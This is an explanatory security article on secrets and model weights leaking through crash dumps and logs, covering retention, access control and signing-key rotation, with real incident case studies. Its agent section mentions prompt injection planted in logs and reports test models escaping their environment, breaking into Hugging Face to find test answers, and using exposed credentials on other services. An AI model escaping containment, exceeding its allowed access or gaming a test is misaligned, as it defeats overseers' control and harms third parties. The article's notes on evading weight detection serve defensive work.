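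5. It encoded them twice in base64 and printed the result in the build log.

GitGuardian, which sells a secret scanner, identified the search pattern and the double encoding. GitHub's masking left the encoded text in place, so in a public project anyone could open the log and decode it with two simple commands. heise online's *Attack via GitHub action tool spied out secrets* lists private RSA keys among the kinds of secret the code put into logs.

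The damage was much smaller than one would expect from the number of users. GitGuardian found 1,104 builds that had run during the attack, and 276 of them showed signs of compromise. Those 276 builds had exposed 603 secrets, but 466 of these were temporary tokens that expire when the build ends or within 24 hours. When GitGuardian tested the leaked secrets, it could confirm only 1% as still valid. The true number of exposures may be higher, because the owners of 237 repositories had already deleted the logs of 256 builds.

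GitHub describes its masking as a guard against accidents and "not a true security boundary", since code that can read a secret can also disguise it. A scanner that decodes text before searching would have caught the double encoding used here, though not every possible disguise. GitGuardian found affected logs by searching for the doubly encoded form of "github_token". The attackers took the secrets from memory, so a project that had never printed a secret in its logs was just as exposed.

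### Recognising model weights

Secret scanners don't work on weights, which have no password-like format and no service to test them on. But weights are large, so in a debugging environment where a normal file is a few megabytes, the company can flag every file over 100 MB. In the trillion-parameter example, even one GPU's 2 GB shard would stand out. The rule also flags datasets and container images, and it misses weights cut into small pieces. Splitting the full 2 TB into 100 MB pieces would make 20,000 files, so adding up the sizes of all the files in a folder, or all the files one account has copied, would help to catch them.

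Most weight files also have a recognisable header. A safetensors file, for example, starts with the length of a list, followed by the list itself, which gives the name, number type and dimensions of every tensor (an array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer). A scanner can read the header quickly, even if someone has renamed the file. The list also helps to distinguish the company's own models from the many public ones that researchers keep on their machines. But if someone splits the file, only the first piece has the header, and weights in a crash dump have none.

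Weights without a header still have a statistical pattern. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte format for training, one byte holds the sign and most of the exponent, which gives the rough size of the number. Most weights in a layer are similar in size, so this byte takes only a few values, while the other byte looks nearly random. Long stretches of memory with this alternation are probably weights, gradients or other model data. The pattern doesn't identify whose model it is, and compressing the file removes the pattern.

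The company can use hashes to identify its own model. A hash of the whole file, like those in a signed manifest, finds only exact copies. Hashes of individual tensors still match if someone repackages the tensors into different files, but not if someone splits the tensors themselves, as training and serving software often does.

A scanner can find fragments of the weights by looking for hashes of small blocks. The 2 TB of weights contain about 488 million blocks of 4 KB, so a list with an 8-byte hash for each takes up 3.9 GB. If the company kept a random 1% of the hashes, the list would take up 39 MB, and a 2 MB fragment would still have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one matching block. The scanner has to test every starting position, because a fragment in a dump won't line up with the original blocks. Each piece also has to contain a whole block to match. Suppose each row of a matrix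 takes up 32 KB. Dividing the rows among eight GPUs leaves 4 KB pieces, which can still match, but dividing them among 16 leaves 2 KB pieces, which are too short.

Converting the weights to lower precision defeats all of these hashes because it changes nearly every byte. The company can add fingerprints for the converted versions it makes, but not for one that a thief makes with other settings. Further training defeats the hashes too. A 4 KB block holds 2,048 weights of 2 bytes each. If training changes 1% of the weights, at random, the chance that a given block stays the same is 0.99^2,048, or about one in a billion.

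Hashes work much better on dumps from serving machines, whose weights change only with a new release, than on dumps from training. If a training process crashes between checkpoints, the weights in its dump match no saved version, so the scanner has to rely on size and statistical patterns.

A more robust method is to compare the numbers themselves. Rounding and light further training change most weights only slightly, so a copy's weights should still be close to the original's. Comparing only their plus and minus signs might be enough. In a sample of 2,048 weights, an unrelated model would have the same sign in about half the positions, give or take a few per cent, while a lightly altered copy should match in nearly all of them. This method is slow because the scanner has to find which part of the model a fragment came from. It also needs reference values from the real weights, so the company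 should give it a small sample rather than put another full copy on the scanning machine.

| Method | Works after sharding? | After conversion to lower precision? | After further training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File size | Yes, if the shards are still large | Usually | Yes |
| Format header | Yes, if each shard is a complete file | Yes, if the new format has a known header | Yes |
| Hash of the whole file | No | No | No |
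| Hash of each tensor | Only if the tensors stay whole | No | No |
| Hashes of small blocks | Yes, if the pieces are longer than a block | No | No |
| Comparing values | Yes | Usually | Usually, unless the training was extensive |

A thief who has time to encrypt the weights before moving them can evade every check in the table except file size, so these checks are mainly useful for finding copies that employees have left behind by accident.

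### After someone has copied the file

When a scanner finds a secret in a crash dump, the company can often keep the dump and remove only the secret. It should overwrite the secret with the same number of zero bytes rather than cut it out, because debuggers rely on every item staying at its recorded position. Some scanners also list each secret in plain text in their reports, which creates a new file containing all of them. A report that gives each secret's location and a keyed fingerprint is enough to find and remove the secrets.

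Scrubbing a file doesn't change its copies, so those in fault reports and backups still contain the secret. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, which analysed a sample of 17,022 add-ons for AI agents. Removing a secret from the original add-on often didn't help, because other developers had already copied the add-on. Debugging output was behind 73.5% of the vulnerabilities, because the software that runs the agents passes the language model whatever an add-on prints.

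For this reason, GitHub's *Secrets* advises anyone who finds an unmasked secret in a log to delete the log and replace the secret. Replacing the secret matters more, because it makes every copy useless, including those that nobody knows about. Before deleting the log, the company should record where it was, what it contained and who had opened it, in case it later needs to work out how a theft happened.

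If the file contains weights, the company can delete it and check the access records for downloads, but it can't stop a copy from working by replacing anything. A clean scan afterwards shows at most that the scanner recognises no weights in the places it searched, so stolen copies could still exist elsewhere.

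## Controlling who can read diagnostic files and when they are deleted

Scrubbing removes only the secrets that a scan found, so a scrubbed dump may still contain others. A company therefore has to decide which engineers may open a dump, where they may open it, and when to delete it.

### Where engineers should open a dump

Suppose one of the 1,024 training processes crashes with CPU dumps turned on and leaves a 28 GB file full of checkpoint data. An engineer can examine the file inside production, work from a reduced extract, or move the whole file to the debugging environment.

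To examine a crash dump inside production, an engineer connects to an analysis machine there, opens the dump with a debugger and takes only notes out. The dump stays in production, so a thief who breaks into the debugging environment won't find it. However, the company has to maintain a second set of debugging tools and give more engineers access to production. It can limit the risk from that access by giving the analysis machine no internet connection and no way to change the live service.

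Having engineers analyze diagnostic files in place over a remote connection protects weights much better than keys, because data can still leave through the engineer's screen. If the connection carries 10 KB a second, copying a 2 GB shard would take more than two days, long enough for someone to notice, while copying a 2 KB key would take a fifth of a second.

A reduced extract is more convenient. A program in production reads the dump and writes a smaller file with the error type, stack trace and software versions. Mozilla processes its users' crash reports into a more readable form, treats every field as protected by default, and makes a field public only after a data review.

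Even a small extract can contain a secret. Firefox's crash reports include a minidump, a compact crash dump. According to *ΔBreakpad* (2017), a minidump includes the stack and the processor registers of every thread, and part of a key could be in either. *Crashing Privacy* proposed masking sensitive values on the user's computer before it sends the report, using a list of keywords that developers choose. Such a list misses whatever the developers didn't think of, so a stack trace without variables is safer.

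It may also be too little to explain the crash. Mozilla's *Understanding Crash Reports* says that many reports lack the data a developer needs to do so. The engineer will then want the original dump, so the company has to keep it in production until the investigation ends.

Moving the whole file makes sense when the specialist or the necessary tool can't work in production. A scanner should search the file first, and a second person should approve the move. The system can then encrypt the file, deliver it to a folder that only the named engineer can open, and set a deletion date. This takes time, perhaps while a large training job stands idle. The approver can't read 28 GB of memory, so they rely on the scanner's result and the engineer's explanation. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests may not read the next one closely.

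An approver who sees one request at a time can also miss how much of the model has been released in total. Each GPU dump from the example's serving machine contains an eighth of the model, so eight separate approvals could release all of it. The approval system should show how much has already been released and to whom. The company should never move a dump of its signing program or a full GPU dump from a serving machine.

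It makes sense to start with the extract, open the original dump in production if the extract isn't enough, and move the dump only if that isn't enough either. Engineers can often diagnose a fault from the name of the function that failed, so they should rarely need to move a dump.

### Access that ends without a reminder

Mozilla employees must request access to crash dumps and get a manager's approval. Under the terms of access, they must open dumps only as necessary, keep them on Mozilla hardware, and delete each one within 30 days. These terms are sensible and take little effort to adopt, but they rely on employees to remember to delete the dumps.

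A system can instead grant an engineer access to one dump for one working day and then withdraw that access. Okta, which sells login services, now similarly lets its customers' administrators request a powerful role and hold it only for as long as they need it. The time limit doesn't affect copies that an engineer has already downloaded, so it works best when engineers read the dump on an analysis machine that blocks downloads.

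Engineers should also use a separate account for dumps, without email, that works only from a dedicated laptop or a locked-down remote desktop. The group that stole Microsoft's key had taken over an engineer's ordinary corporate account, and under this arrangement such an account couldn't be used to read dumps. Engineers will find the arrangement a nuisance, and some will try to copy files to the machine they prefer, so the company should make the dedicated laptop or remote desktop pleasant to use.

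### The theft of Okta's support files

In 2023, an ordinary lapse on a work laptop let an intruder take debugging files belonging to Okta's customers. Okta had more than 18,000 customers, according to Krebs on Security (2023). When one of them reported a fault, Okta's support staff might ask for a HAR file, a recording of the exchanges between a web browser and a website. The file can include a session token, which a website gives the browser after login so the user doesn't have to log in again. Anyone who copies the token can act as that user without a password until the session ends.

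*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that the intruder had access to files associated with 134 customers from 28 September to 17 October 2023. The intruder used tokens from HAR files to take over sessions at five of those customers. According to *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023), Okta's live login service was separate and unaffected. The intruder didn't need to breach it, because the support files already contained working tokens for customers' accounts.

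The intruder got in through a service account, an account meant for a program rather than a person. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely compromised the employee's personal Google account or personal device. It has since blocked personal Chrome profiles on its laptops.

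BeyondTrust (2023), a security company and one of the five customers, reported that one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file at Okta's request on 2 October. Within 30 minutes, the intruder used the token from the file to try to open BeyondTrust's Okta administration page. BeyondTrust's rule admitting only its managed devices blocked the attempt. But the rule didn't apply to Okta's programming interface, where the intruder used the token to create an account named to look like a backup service. BeyondTrust disabled the account before anyone could use it.

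Removing the token from the recording would have protected BeyondTrust. The administrator could also have ended the session before uploading the file, provided that doing so cancelled the token. Automatic deletion would not have helped, because half an hour is shorter than any practical retention period. Deletion is more useful for old files, which an intruder can otherwise collect in bulk. Okta later said it was changing the support system's retention policy.

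### Downloads that Okta's investigators missed

The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, but Okta assumed that 1Password was the victim of malware or phishing. On 2 October, BeyondTrust told Okta that it suspected a breach at Okta.

Okta investigated for 14 days without finding the downloads in its logs. The support system logged one type of event when someone opened a file from a support case, and another when someone went directly to the list of files, as the intruder had. Okta's investigators looked at the first type. On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave them a suspicious network address, and three days later a search for it led them to the service account.

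Okta disabled the account on 17 October and revoked the tokens in the files it knew the intruder had read. But its logs were missing the intruder's final hours of access, and it didn't find the remaining files until 19 October. On 18 October, someone used a stolen token to enter systems at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare noticed the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta warned it. The dates suggest that Cloudflare's token was in one of the files Okta had not yet found, and that a complete log would have let Okta revoke it in time.

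On 28 September, the intruder downloaded a report from Okta's support system. Okta later recreated the report, but with filters that the intruder hadn't used. According to Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023), a further review in November found that the logged download was larger than the recreated file. The intruder's report listed the name and email address of every user of that support system. The review began after 3 November, at least 36 days after the download, so deleting access logs after 30 days would have destroyed the record of the download's size.

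Cloudflare set out to replace the thousands of credentials that had leaked through Okta, but missed four because staff believed that nobody used them. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) describes how an intruder used the four in November to reach Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source code. Revoking an unused credential disrupts nothing, so the belief that nobody used these four was a good reason to revoke them immediately.

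The intruder searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token". Cloudflare then replaced every production credential (more than 5,000) and examined and deleted every HAR file on the wiki in case it contained a token.

### Files sent to vendors

In August 2025, Cloudflare had a breach similar to Okta's. Intruders stole the credential of a chatbot connected to its customer-support database and copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but some had done so. The company found 104 Cloudflare access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. It found no sign that anyone had misused them (Cloudflare, 2025).

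A company that sends a dump to a vendor accepts the same risk. It can avoid that risk by sending a test program that reproduces the fault with random weights, or by letting the vendor's engineer use the analysis machine under supervision. If the vendor needs the file itself, the company should scrub it, replace any credentials it contained, and agree on a deletion date with the vendor.

The contract should also entitle the company to the vendor's records of who opened the file, because the company usually has no other way to check what happened inside the vendor's system. BeyondTrust asked Okta for such records on 11 October and received some on 13 October, but they contained discrepancies.

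### What changes when AI agents read the logs

An AI agent looking for the cause of a fault can read thousands of log files in an hour and start its own test jobs, whereas an engineer may open a handful of dumps in a week. The software that runs the agent passes what it reads to a language model, often on another company's servers. It may also save a transcript, which is a new diagnostic file containing any secrets the agent read. An attacker who can get text into a log, perhaps by sending the service a strange request, may be able to plant instructions that the agent follows.

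An agent may also use the credentials it finds. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder collected credentials for the company's cloud services and computing clusters and moved through several internal clusters. OpenAI (2026) reports that during the incident the models also used credentials publicly exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services.

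The Hugging Face case shows that capable agents can find stored credentials and use them to move from one system to another. The models had a hacking task, so the case doesn't show how often an ordinary debugging agent would do this. Hugging Face also didn't say in its disclosure whether any of the credentials came from logs or dumps. A company should still assume that an agent with access to a log can use any working credential in it.

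The agent should therefore have a separate account for each job, with access only to the files for that fault and credentials that expire when the job ends. If a test job needs data from the checkpoint storage, a separate program can hold the storage token and fetch the data, so that the agent never receives the token. In ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, Art Gilliland, who runs the identity-security company Delinea, warned against giving agents standing access like that of human accounts. His company sells products for this problem, but the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, gave similar advice, recommending that agents be treated as privileged participants instead of passive software, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*.

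Agents can also reduce the number of people who see a secret. Hugging Face used them to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack in hours, when this would usually take days. It ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines after commercial services had blocked the requests because they contained attack code. This kept the credentials in the records inside the company. An agent on the analysis machine could examine a dump in the same way, provided it can report only approved fields, such as the function that failed and the type of error.

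### Why deleted files survive

Storage systems can delete files automatically at a set age, but someone has to turn this on. Mozilla's policy was to keep crash data for 12 months, but one of its engineers pointed out that the storage had no expiry rules. Mozilla left this unfixed for some time and, according to its *set 12 month TTL on raw and processed crash buckets*, set a 365-day limit only after a large clean-up that began in December 2017.

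Mozilla's storage measured a file's age from its upload date. Under such a rule, copying a dump to another storage area restarts its retention period. The company should calculate the deletion date from the day of the crash and attach it to every copy.

Many storage systems also keep the old version of a file when someone deletes or replaces it. Backups and snapshots, which preserve the contents of a disk at one moment, may include the file too. If a dump expires after seven days and the storage keeps old versions for another 30, the file is recoverable until day 37. If nightly backups include old versions and the company keeps each backup for 90 days, the last copy disappears on about day 127.

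The simplest option is to store dumps in an area that keeps no old versions, snapshots or backups. Losing a dump to a disk failure is annoying, but the training job doesn't need the file to restart. If the company can't exclude dumps from its backups, it can encrypt the dumps with a separate key and destroy that key on the deletion date.

Retention policies often omit these extra copies. Mozilla's *Develop a data retention policy for Input* concerns a service that collected users' feedback. An engineer working on the draft policy noticed that it left out web logs, database dumps and backups. The engineer also had "no idea" where the web logs were.

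### Proving that a file is gone

The clean-up in December 2017 followed a bug that made Firefox submit crash reports without users' consent. Mozilla couldn't tell these reports from those users had chosen to send, so it decided to delete all of them up to that point, hundreds of terabytes of data. According to the request, the task would not be finished until the files were "totally gone". Mozilla's engineer marked the request as resolved after confirming that a sample of the files had expiry tags, although the deletion would take another 48 hours or more.

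An expiry tag shows only that the system should delete the file. Someone should confirm the deletion by trying to open the file, listing its old versions, and searching the snapshots and the backup catalogue. The company can record the file's hash, the time of deletion and the results of these checks. The checks don't cover copies on a laptop or at a vendor, so the access record should list every download and transfer.

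A legal hold is an instruction to preserve material that may be evidence in a lawsuit or an official investigation, and it overrides a file's normal deletion date. If a company applies the hold to a whole storage area, it may also preserve thousands of unrelated dumps.

When a dump under a legal hold contains a signing key, the company should revoke the key and move one encrypted copy of the dump to storage that only the investigators and lawyers can open. It can delete the other copies if the lawyers agree. It can't revoke weights, so it should keep a dump that contains a large part of the model on a disk with no network connection. Someone also has to be responsible for reviewing each hold regularly, or the company may keep the file long after the case ends.

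### How long to keep each kind of record

A single retention period for all diagnostic data would be too long for dumps or too short for the records of who opened them. Under a past policy, Mozilla kept raw crash reports for 6 months and processed ones for 3, 6 or 12 months, depending on whether they came from test versions or the finished browser. It kept overall crash rates indefinitely.

The following periods would be reasonable for the company in the running example. They are judgements, and a company with other faults or legal duties may need different ones.

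| Record | Proposed retention period | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dump | 7 days after the crash | Up to 30 days if an engineer is still using it and a manager approves; longer under a legal hold |
| Record of who opened the dump | 3 years | If the dump could have contained a key, at least 2 years after services stop accepting the key |
| Training log | Until 6 months after the run ends | Measurements such as the training error, for as long as the company uses the model |

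A week is long enough for an engineer to look at most dumps and ask for more time if necessary. Deleting dumps after a week also limits how much of the model can accumulate. Suppose the company's serving machines leave one full GPU dump a day, each from one of the eight positions at random. If the company keeps dumps for 90 days, the folder will almost certainly contain the whole model. At 14 days, the chance at any given moment is about 19%. At seven days it is zero, because the folder holds only seven dumps and a full set needs eight. An intruder who stays for several weeks, as Okta's did, could still copy each dump as it appears.

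Access records have to last much longer because companies often discover thefts late. On Microsoft's original theory, its key was in a dump from April 2021, and the State Department noticed the intrusion 26 months later. Access records kept for only two years could have been deleted by then. The Cyber Safety Review Board's recommended minimum of two years after a key expires could also have been too short, because the certificate for Microsoft's key expired in 2021 and services went on accepting the key until 2023. It is safer to count the two years from the day services stop accepting the key. Weights have no such date, so access records also need a fixed minimum. Three years would have covered the 26 months in Microsoft's case.

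These records take up little space. At 500 bytes each, a million a day for three years would come to about 550 GB, or 4% of one resumable checkpoint. Each should include the person, account, device, time and reason, the file's hash, and the number of bytes transferred. The byte count exposed Okta's mistake about the report. The records shouldn't include anything from the dump itself, or they would need the same protection as the dump. Because they contain data about employees, the company should check how long privacy law lets it keep them.

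The people who can read dumps shouldn't be able to change the records of who accessed them. In 2025, intruders copied data from Cloudflare and, less than half a minute after finishing, deleted the job they had used to extract it, which removed the main evidence. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs that the intruders hadn't deleted. A company can immediately copy each new access record to a separate system whose administrator has no access to the dumps.

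Engineers need training logs for longer than crash dumps, because they compare new failures with earlier ones and may discover a problem only when they test the finished model. In a 90-day run, the oldest entries would last about nine months. In 2026, a participant in a discussion at Mozilla asked whether a crash was still worth fixing if it hadn't happened again within the six months for which Mozilla kept reports. The participant also wanted to compare new crashes with old ones and suggested attaching useful reports to the bug's description. This would help engineers, but the attached copy would outlast the original unless it had its own deletion date.

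Deleting dumps after a week makes some investigations harder. If a company finds out two years later that someone stole a key, the access records may show who copied a dump, but investigators can no longer search that dump for the key. The company can reduce this problem by checking each dump for every key it has registered before deleting the dump, and keeping the result with the access record. For RSA keys, the check should use the division test on the raw memory. Investigators could then rule out many dumps, though a negative result would not cover keys that the company hadn't registered or damaged copies that the test couldn't recognise.

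## Storing, rotating and revoking signing keys

A company that signs with a hardware security module (HSM) has less need to search its crash dumps for keys. It should also replace its keys on a schedule, so that any leaked copy eventually stops working.

### How an HSM signs without releasing the key

Suppose the company in the running example moves its model-signing key from an encrypted file into an HSM. The program that signs a release now does the following:

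1. It prepares the manifest as before and hashes it.
2. It logs in to the HSM with a credential, such as a PIN or an access token.
3. It sends the HSM the manifest's hash and the name of the key to use.
4. The HSM computes the signature in its own memory and returns it.

If the program crashes, its dump can contain the manifest, the signature and the credential, but not the key. The operating system can't read the HSM's memory, so a dump of the whole machine or a virtual machine snapshot won't contain the key either.

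Many companies put a signing service between the HSM and everything else. Release programs send signing requests to the service over the network, and only the service has the HSM's credential. A company without an HSM can keep the key in the service's memory. The key could then end up in a dump, but only on that one machine, where the company can turn off dumps and limit logins to very few people.

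The service can also check what it signs. An HSM signs any hash it receives, and a hash doesn't show whether the model files were altered. A signing service can confirm that the files came from an approved release job and that a second person agreed to the release, then compute the hash itself. Human approval is practical for models because they are released rarely. A service that signs access tokens may handle thousands of requests a second, so its checks have to be automatic.

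### What a thief can do without the key

When an HSM holds the signing key, the attacker's target becomes the credential used to request signatures. Anyone who steals that credential and can reach the signing service can get an altered model signed.

Losing the credential is still less damaging than losing the key. A thief with the key can sign files on their own computer, unseen by the company, for as long as anyone accepts the key. With only the credential, the thief has to send every request to the company's service, which can log it, and gets no more signatures once the company cancels the credential. Signatures already issued remain valid, so the company needs the log to find out which files to reject.

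In April 2026, intruders got certificates from DigiCert without needing an existing signing key. DigiCert is a certificate authority (CA), a company that issues certificates stating who owns a public key. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026), the intruders sent DigiCert's support staff a malicious file disguised as a customer's screenshot. They then used the support portal to read the initialization codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. A code and an approved order were enough to collect a certificate, and criminals used some of them to sign malware.

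Criminals can also open accounts with a signing service. TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service* (2026) describes a group that used stolen identities to do this with Microsoft's Azure Artifact Signing. The group obtained more than 1,000 certificates, each valid for only 72 hours, and sold signatures to other criminals. One buyer signed a fake Microsoft Teams installer that led to ransomware. Secure key storage and short certificate lifetimes did not prevent this, because the criminals did not need to steal a key.

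### How eMudhra's keys got out of their HSMs

Companies sometimes need to copy a key from one HSM to another, for a backup or a second site. Normally, the first HSM wraps the key, encrypting it so that only the second can read it. The Indian CA eMudhra did this with its own script, which exposed the keys.

On 30 April 2025, eMudhra generated 16 keys for signing certificates. It planned to move them to HSMs from a different manufacturer in the United States and Europe, but transfers between different manufacturers' HSMs are limited. *eMudhra security incident* (Mahadik, 2026) reports that the company also faced a deadline, because new browser rules would take effect that June, and that supply problems would have delayed shipping the hardware. Its staff wrote a Python script to wrap and unwrap the keys, then rehearsed the transfer with the HSM's certified security mode switched off. *eMudhra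 Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, during the rehearsal, the script read the private keys into an ordinary computer's memory and built new copies from them.

A mistake in one line of the script cut its copies of eight keys to a single byte each. The copies had almost the same labels as the originals, and staff sent them for certification. A byte has only 256 possible values, so anyone could find these private keys by trying them all. The keys still made valid signatures, and their certificates passed two rounds of audits before a researcher reported them in October 2026. eMudhra acknowledged that it would have caught the fault by testing the keys' strength or by comparing the certified public keys with the ones it had first generated.

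The other eight keys were RSA keys, which the script left at full strength, but their private parts, including one of the primes, had been in the memory of a Python process. If that process had crashed, a crash dump could have contained enough to rebuild the keys. eMudhra first said the incident hadn't affected these keys, but it revoked their certificates in November 2026, 18 months after the rehearsal, because the computer's logs and files couldn't reliably show how the script had handled the keys.

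The HSMs worked correctly throughout. A company that relies on HSMs should therefore also inventory every computer that creates, moves or backs up keys. It is safer still to generate a separate key in each HSM and have customers' software accept both public keys, because then nobody has to move a key.

### Rotating a key in five steps

Suppose the example company also signs access tokens, which its training jobs use to reach the checkpoint storage. Each token is valid for seven days. The services that check tokens keep a copy of the company's list of public keys and refresh it once a day. To rotate the signing key, the company should:

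1. Publish the new public key next to the old one, and wait until every service has it.
2. Start signing with the new key.
3. Wait seven days for the last of the old tokens to expire.
4. Reject the old key by removing it from the list and clearing the services' copies.
5. Destroy the old private key, including any backups.

Each step can go wrong in two ways.

| Step | How it can cause an outage | How it can leave the old key accepted |
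| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the new key | Signing starts before every service has refreshed its list, so some reject good tokens | A service has the old key in its settings and never reads the list |
| Start signing with it | Some old software can't handle the new key | One signing server keeps using the old key, so the company postpones rejecting it |
| Wait for old tokens to expire | The company waits for less than a token's lifetime, and running jobs lose access | Somebody extends the wait for one slow team and sets no new end date |
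| Reject the old key | A forgotten program is still using an old token | A service keeps its saved copy or ignores expiry dates |
| Destroy the old key | The new key fails, and the company can't go back | If any service still accepts the key, a thief's copy still works |

An engineer who has caused an outage at the second step may be reluctant to try again, and Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys after such an outage. Automation and frequent practice help. Before the fourth step, the company can count how many tokens signed with the old key each service still receives, and fix whatever is sending them. Between the fourth and fifth steps, the company should send every service a token signed with the old key, for a test account that has no access to anything, and confirm that the service rejects it. After the fifth step, nobody at the company can make such a token.

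If somebody has stolen the key, the company has to reject it at once instead of waiting seven days. This cancels every token signed with it, so users must log in again and jobs need new tokens. If the services already have the public key of a spare, the company can start signing with the spare within minutes. The spare's private key should be in a separate HSM, or one theft might take both private keys.

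### How long a leaked key stays useful

Rotation limits how long a thief can use a key. Suppose a key signs for S days and services accept it for A more days. If it leaks t days after it starts signing, the thief has S + A − t days to use it. The average over the signing period is S/2 + A days.

For a key that signs for 90 days and is accepted for another 7, the average is 45 + 7 = 52 days and the maximum is 97. The table gives the result for other schedules.

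| Key signs for | Services accept it for another | Average time a leaked copy is useful | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 days | 1 day | 15 days | 29 days |
| 90 days | 7 days | 52 days | 97 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 135 days | 180 days |
| 3 years | 7 days | about 555 days | 1,102 days |

In the third row, the company gives a training job a token that lasts for the whole 90-day run. Services must then accept the old key for 90 days after it stops signing, which more than doubles the average. The company should issue short-lived tokens and have the job renew them.

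A forgotten dump can last much longer than any of these keys. Under Microsoft's original theory, its key had been in a dump for 26 months by the time anyone noticed the intrusion. A key on the 90-day schedule would have been useless for almost two years by then.

Rotation does much less against a thief who gets the dump early. Services always accept the key for the first week after the crash. If the crash happened at a random moment in the 90 days, there is a 74% chance that they still accept it after 30 days, and a 41% chance after 60 days. If a company deletes its dumps after seven days, any dump stolen from the official folder will therefore expose a working key, and rotation mainly helps when someone steals a copy that deletion missed.

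Even 52 days is long enough for a thief to do what Storm-0558 did with an average leaked key on this schedule, since the group read some of its victims' mail for at least six weeks, or 42 days. The figure also assumes that the thief steals only one key, but an intruder who still has access to the company's key store can take the new one too.

### How often to replace a key

*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, suggests using a private signature key for at most about one to three years and then destroying it. Barker and Barker chose this limit mainly because the chance that someone gains access to a key grows with time, and much less because of any weakness in the mathematics. They describe their figures as rough, and allow shorter periods where a compromise would do more damage.

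The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and software companies agree on rules for public certificates, cut the maximum life of a code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days, effective 1 March 2026 (*Ballot CSC-31*, 2025). AppViewX's *Code Signing Certificates Drop to 460 Days in 2026* says the private keys must be in certified hardware. The limit for website certificates fell from 397 days to about 200 in March 2026, and DigiCert's *End of 397-day public TLS/SSL certificates* says it will change again.

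A company can renew a certificate without changing the key pair, in which case a stolen copy of the private key also works with the new certificate. Barker and Barker say that all the certificates for one key, taken together, should not outlast the key's planned life. Anyone checking whether a company rotates its keys should compare the public keys as well as the certificate dates.

These rules don't apply to the keys a company uses for its own access tokens, and three years would be far too long for those. Microsoft's target of four weeks is more suitable, and the example company could meet it because it controls the services that need the new public key. When a model-signing key changes, every customer's software needs the new public key, so frequent changes would cause failures and might lead customers to turn the signature check off. Replacing the key once a year is defensible if it never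 leaves its HSM.

### Decryption keys and timestamped signatures

Expiry works for a signing key because other people's software can reject its signatures. It doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen decryption key, because decrypting a file doesn't require anyone else's software to accept the key. A thief who has copied an encrypted file, such as one containing model weights, and its key can read the file years after the company stopped using that key, even if the company has re-encrypted the original with a new one.

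The owner often can't destroy an old decryption key either, because older files can't be read without it. Barker and Barker therefore allow a private decryption key to stay in use after the matching public key is retired. With signatures, the public key may stay in use for years longer than the private key, so that people can still check old signatures.

Code signatures need to remain valid after the signing certificate expires, because a customer may install a program two years after the company signed it. To make this possible, the company has a timestamping service add a signed date to the signature. The customer's software can then check that the program was signed while the certificate was valid, and accept it. As certificate lifetimes get shorter, more software will depend on these timestamps.

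The same rule also helps a thief, because malware they signed and timestamped before the certificate expired can remain trusted afterwards. They can't sign new malware with the expired certificate, because the timestamping service uses its own clock. To stop the earlier malware from being trusted, the company has to revoke the certificate. On Windows, the CA can backdate the revocation to the day of the theft, so that genuine programs with earlier timestamps continue to work. To do this, the company has to know when the key was stolen, and Microsoft never found out when its own key was stolen.

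### Signing a model with a key that lasts minutes

The open-source project Sigstore avoids long-lived signing keys altogether. The model-signing tool from OpenSSF supports it, along with ordinary key pairs and self-signed certificates, and works with models of any format and size, according to Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, and the OpenSSF project page. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for every model. A training job would use it as follows:

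1. The job gets an identity token, a short-lived credential stating which workflow it is.
2. It creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's CA.
3. The CA issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
4. The job signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can remove them.
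6. The job publishes the model with its certificate and proof that the log contains the entry.

A customer can check the signature even after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the job signed the model while the certificate was valid. The customer has to specify whose signature to expect, because otherwise a model signed by a stranger would also pass.

If the job crashes while signing, the dump may still contain the private key, but the key will be useless by the time an engineer opens the file. There is nothing to rotate and no old key to destroy.

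An attacker who gets malicious code running inside the workflow can still use the workflow's identity to request a certificate and sign an altered model in the company's name. The certificate's short lifetime forces the attacker to act while the code is running. TanStack, which makes open-source libraries for web developers, suffered a similar attack in May 2026. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that the attacker used TanStack's build system to steal its publishing token as soon as it was created.

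The log can reveal such an attack if someone at the company compares each new entry with the list of planned releases. But outsiders can also see from the log that the company has signed something, possibly months before an announcement. For internal models, a company may prefer to avoid this disclosure by using a private log or an ordinary key in an HSM. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), proposes tamper-proof records about models in addition to signatures. Sigstore's developers hope these records will also speed up the response to a compromise.

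### OpenAI's exposed certificate

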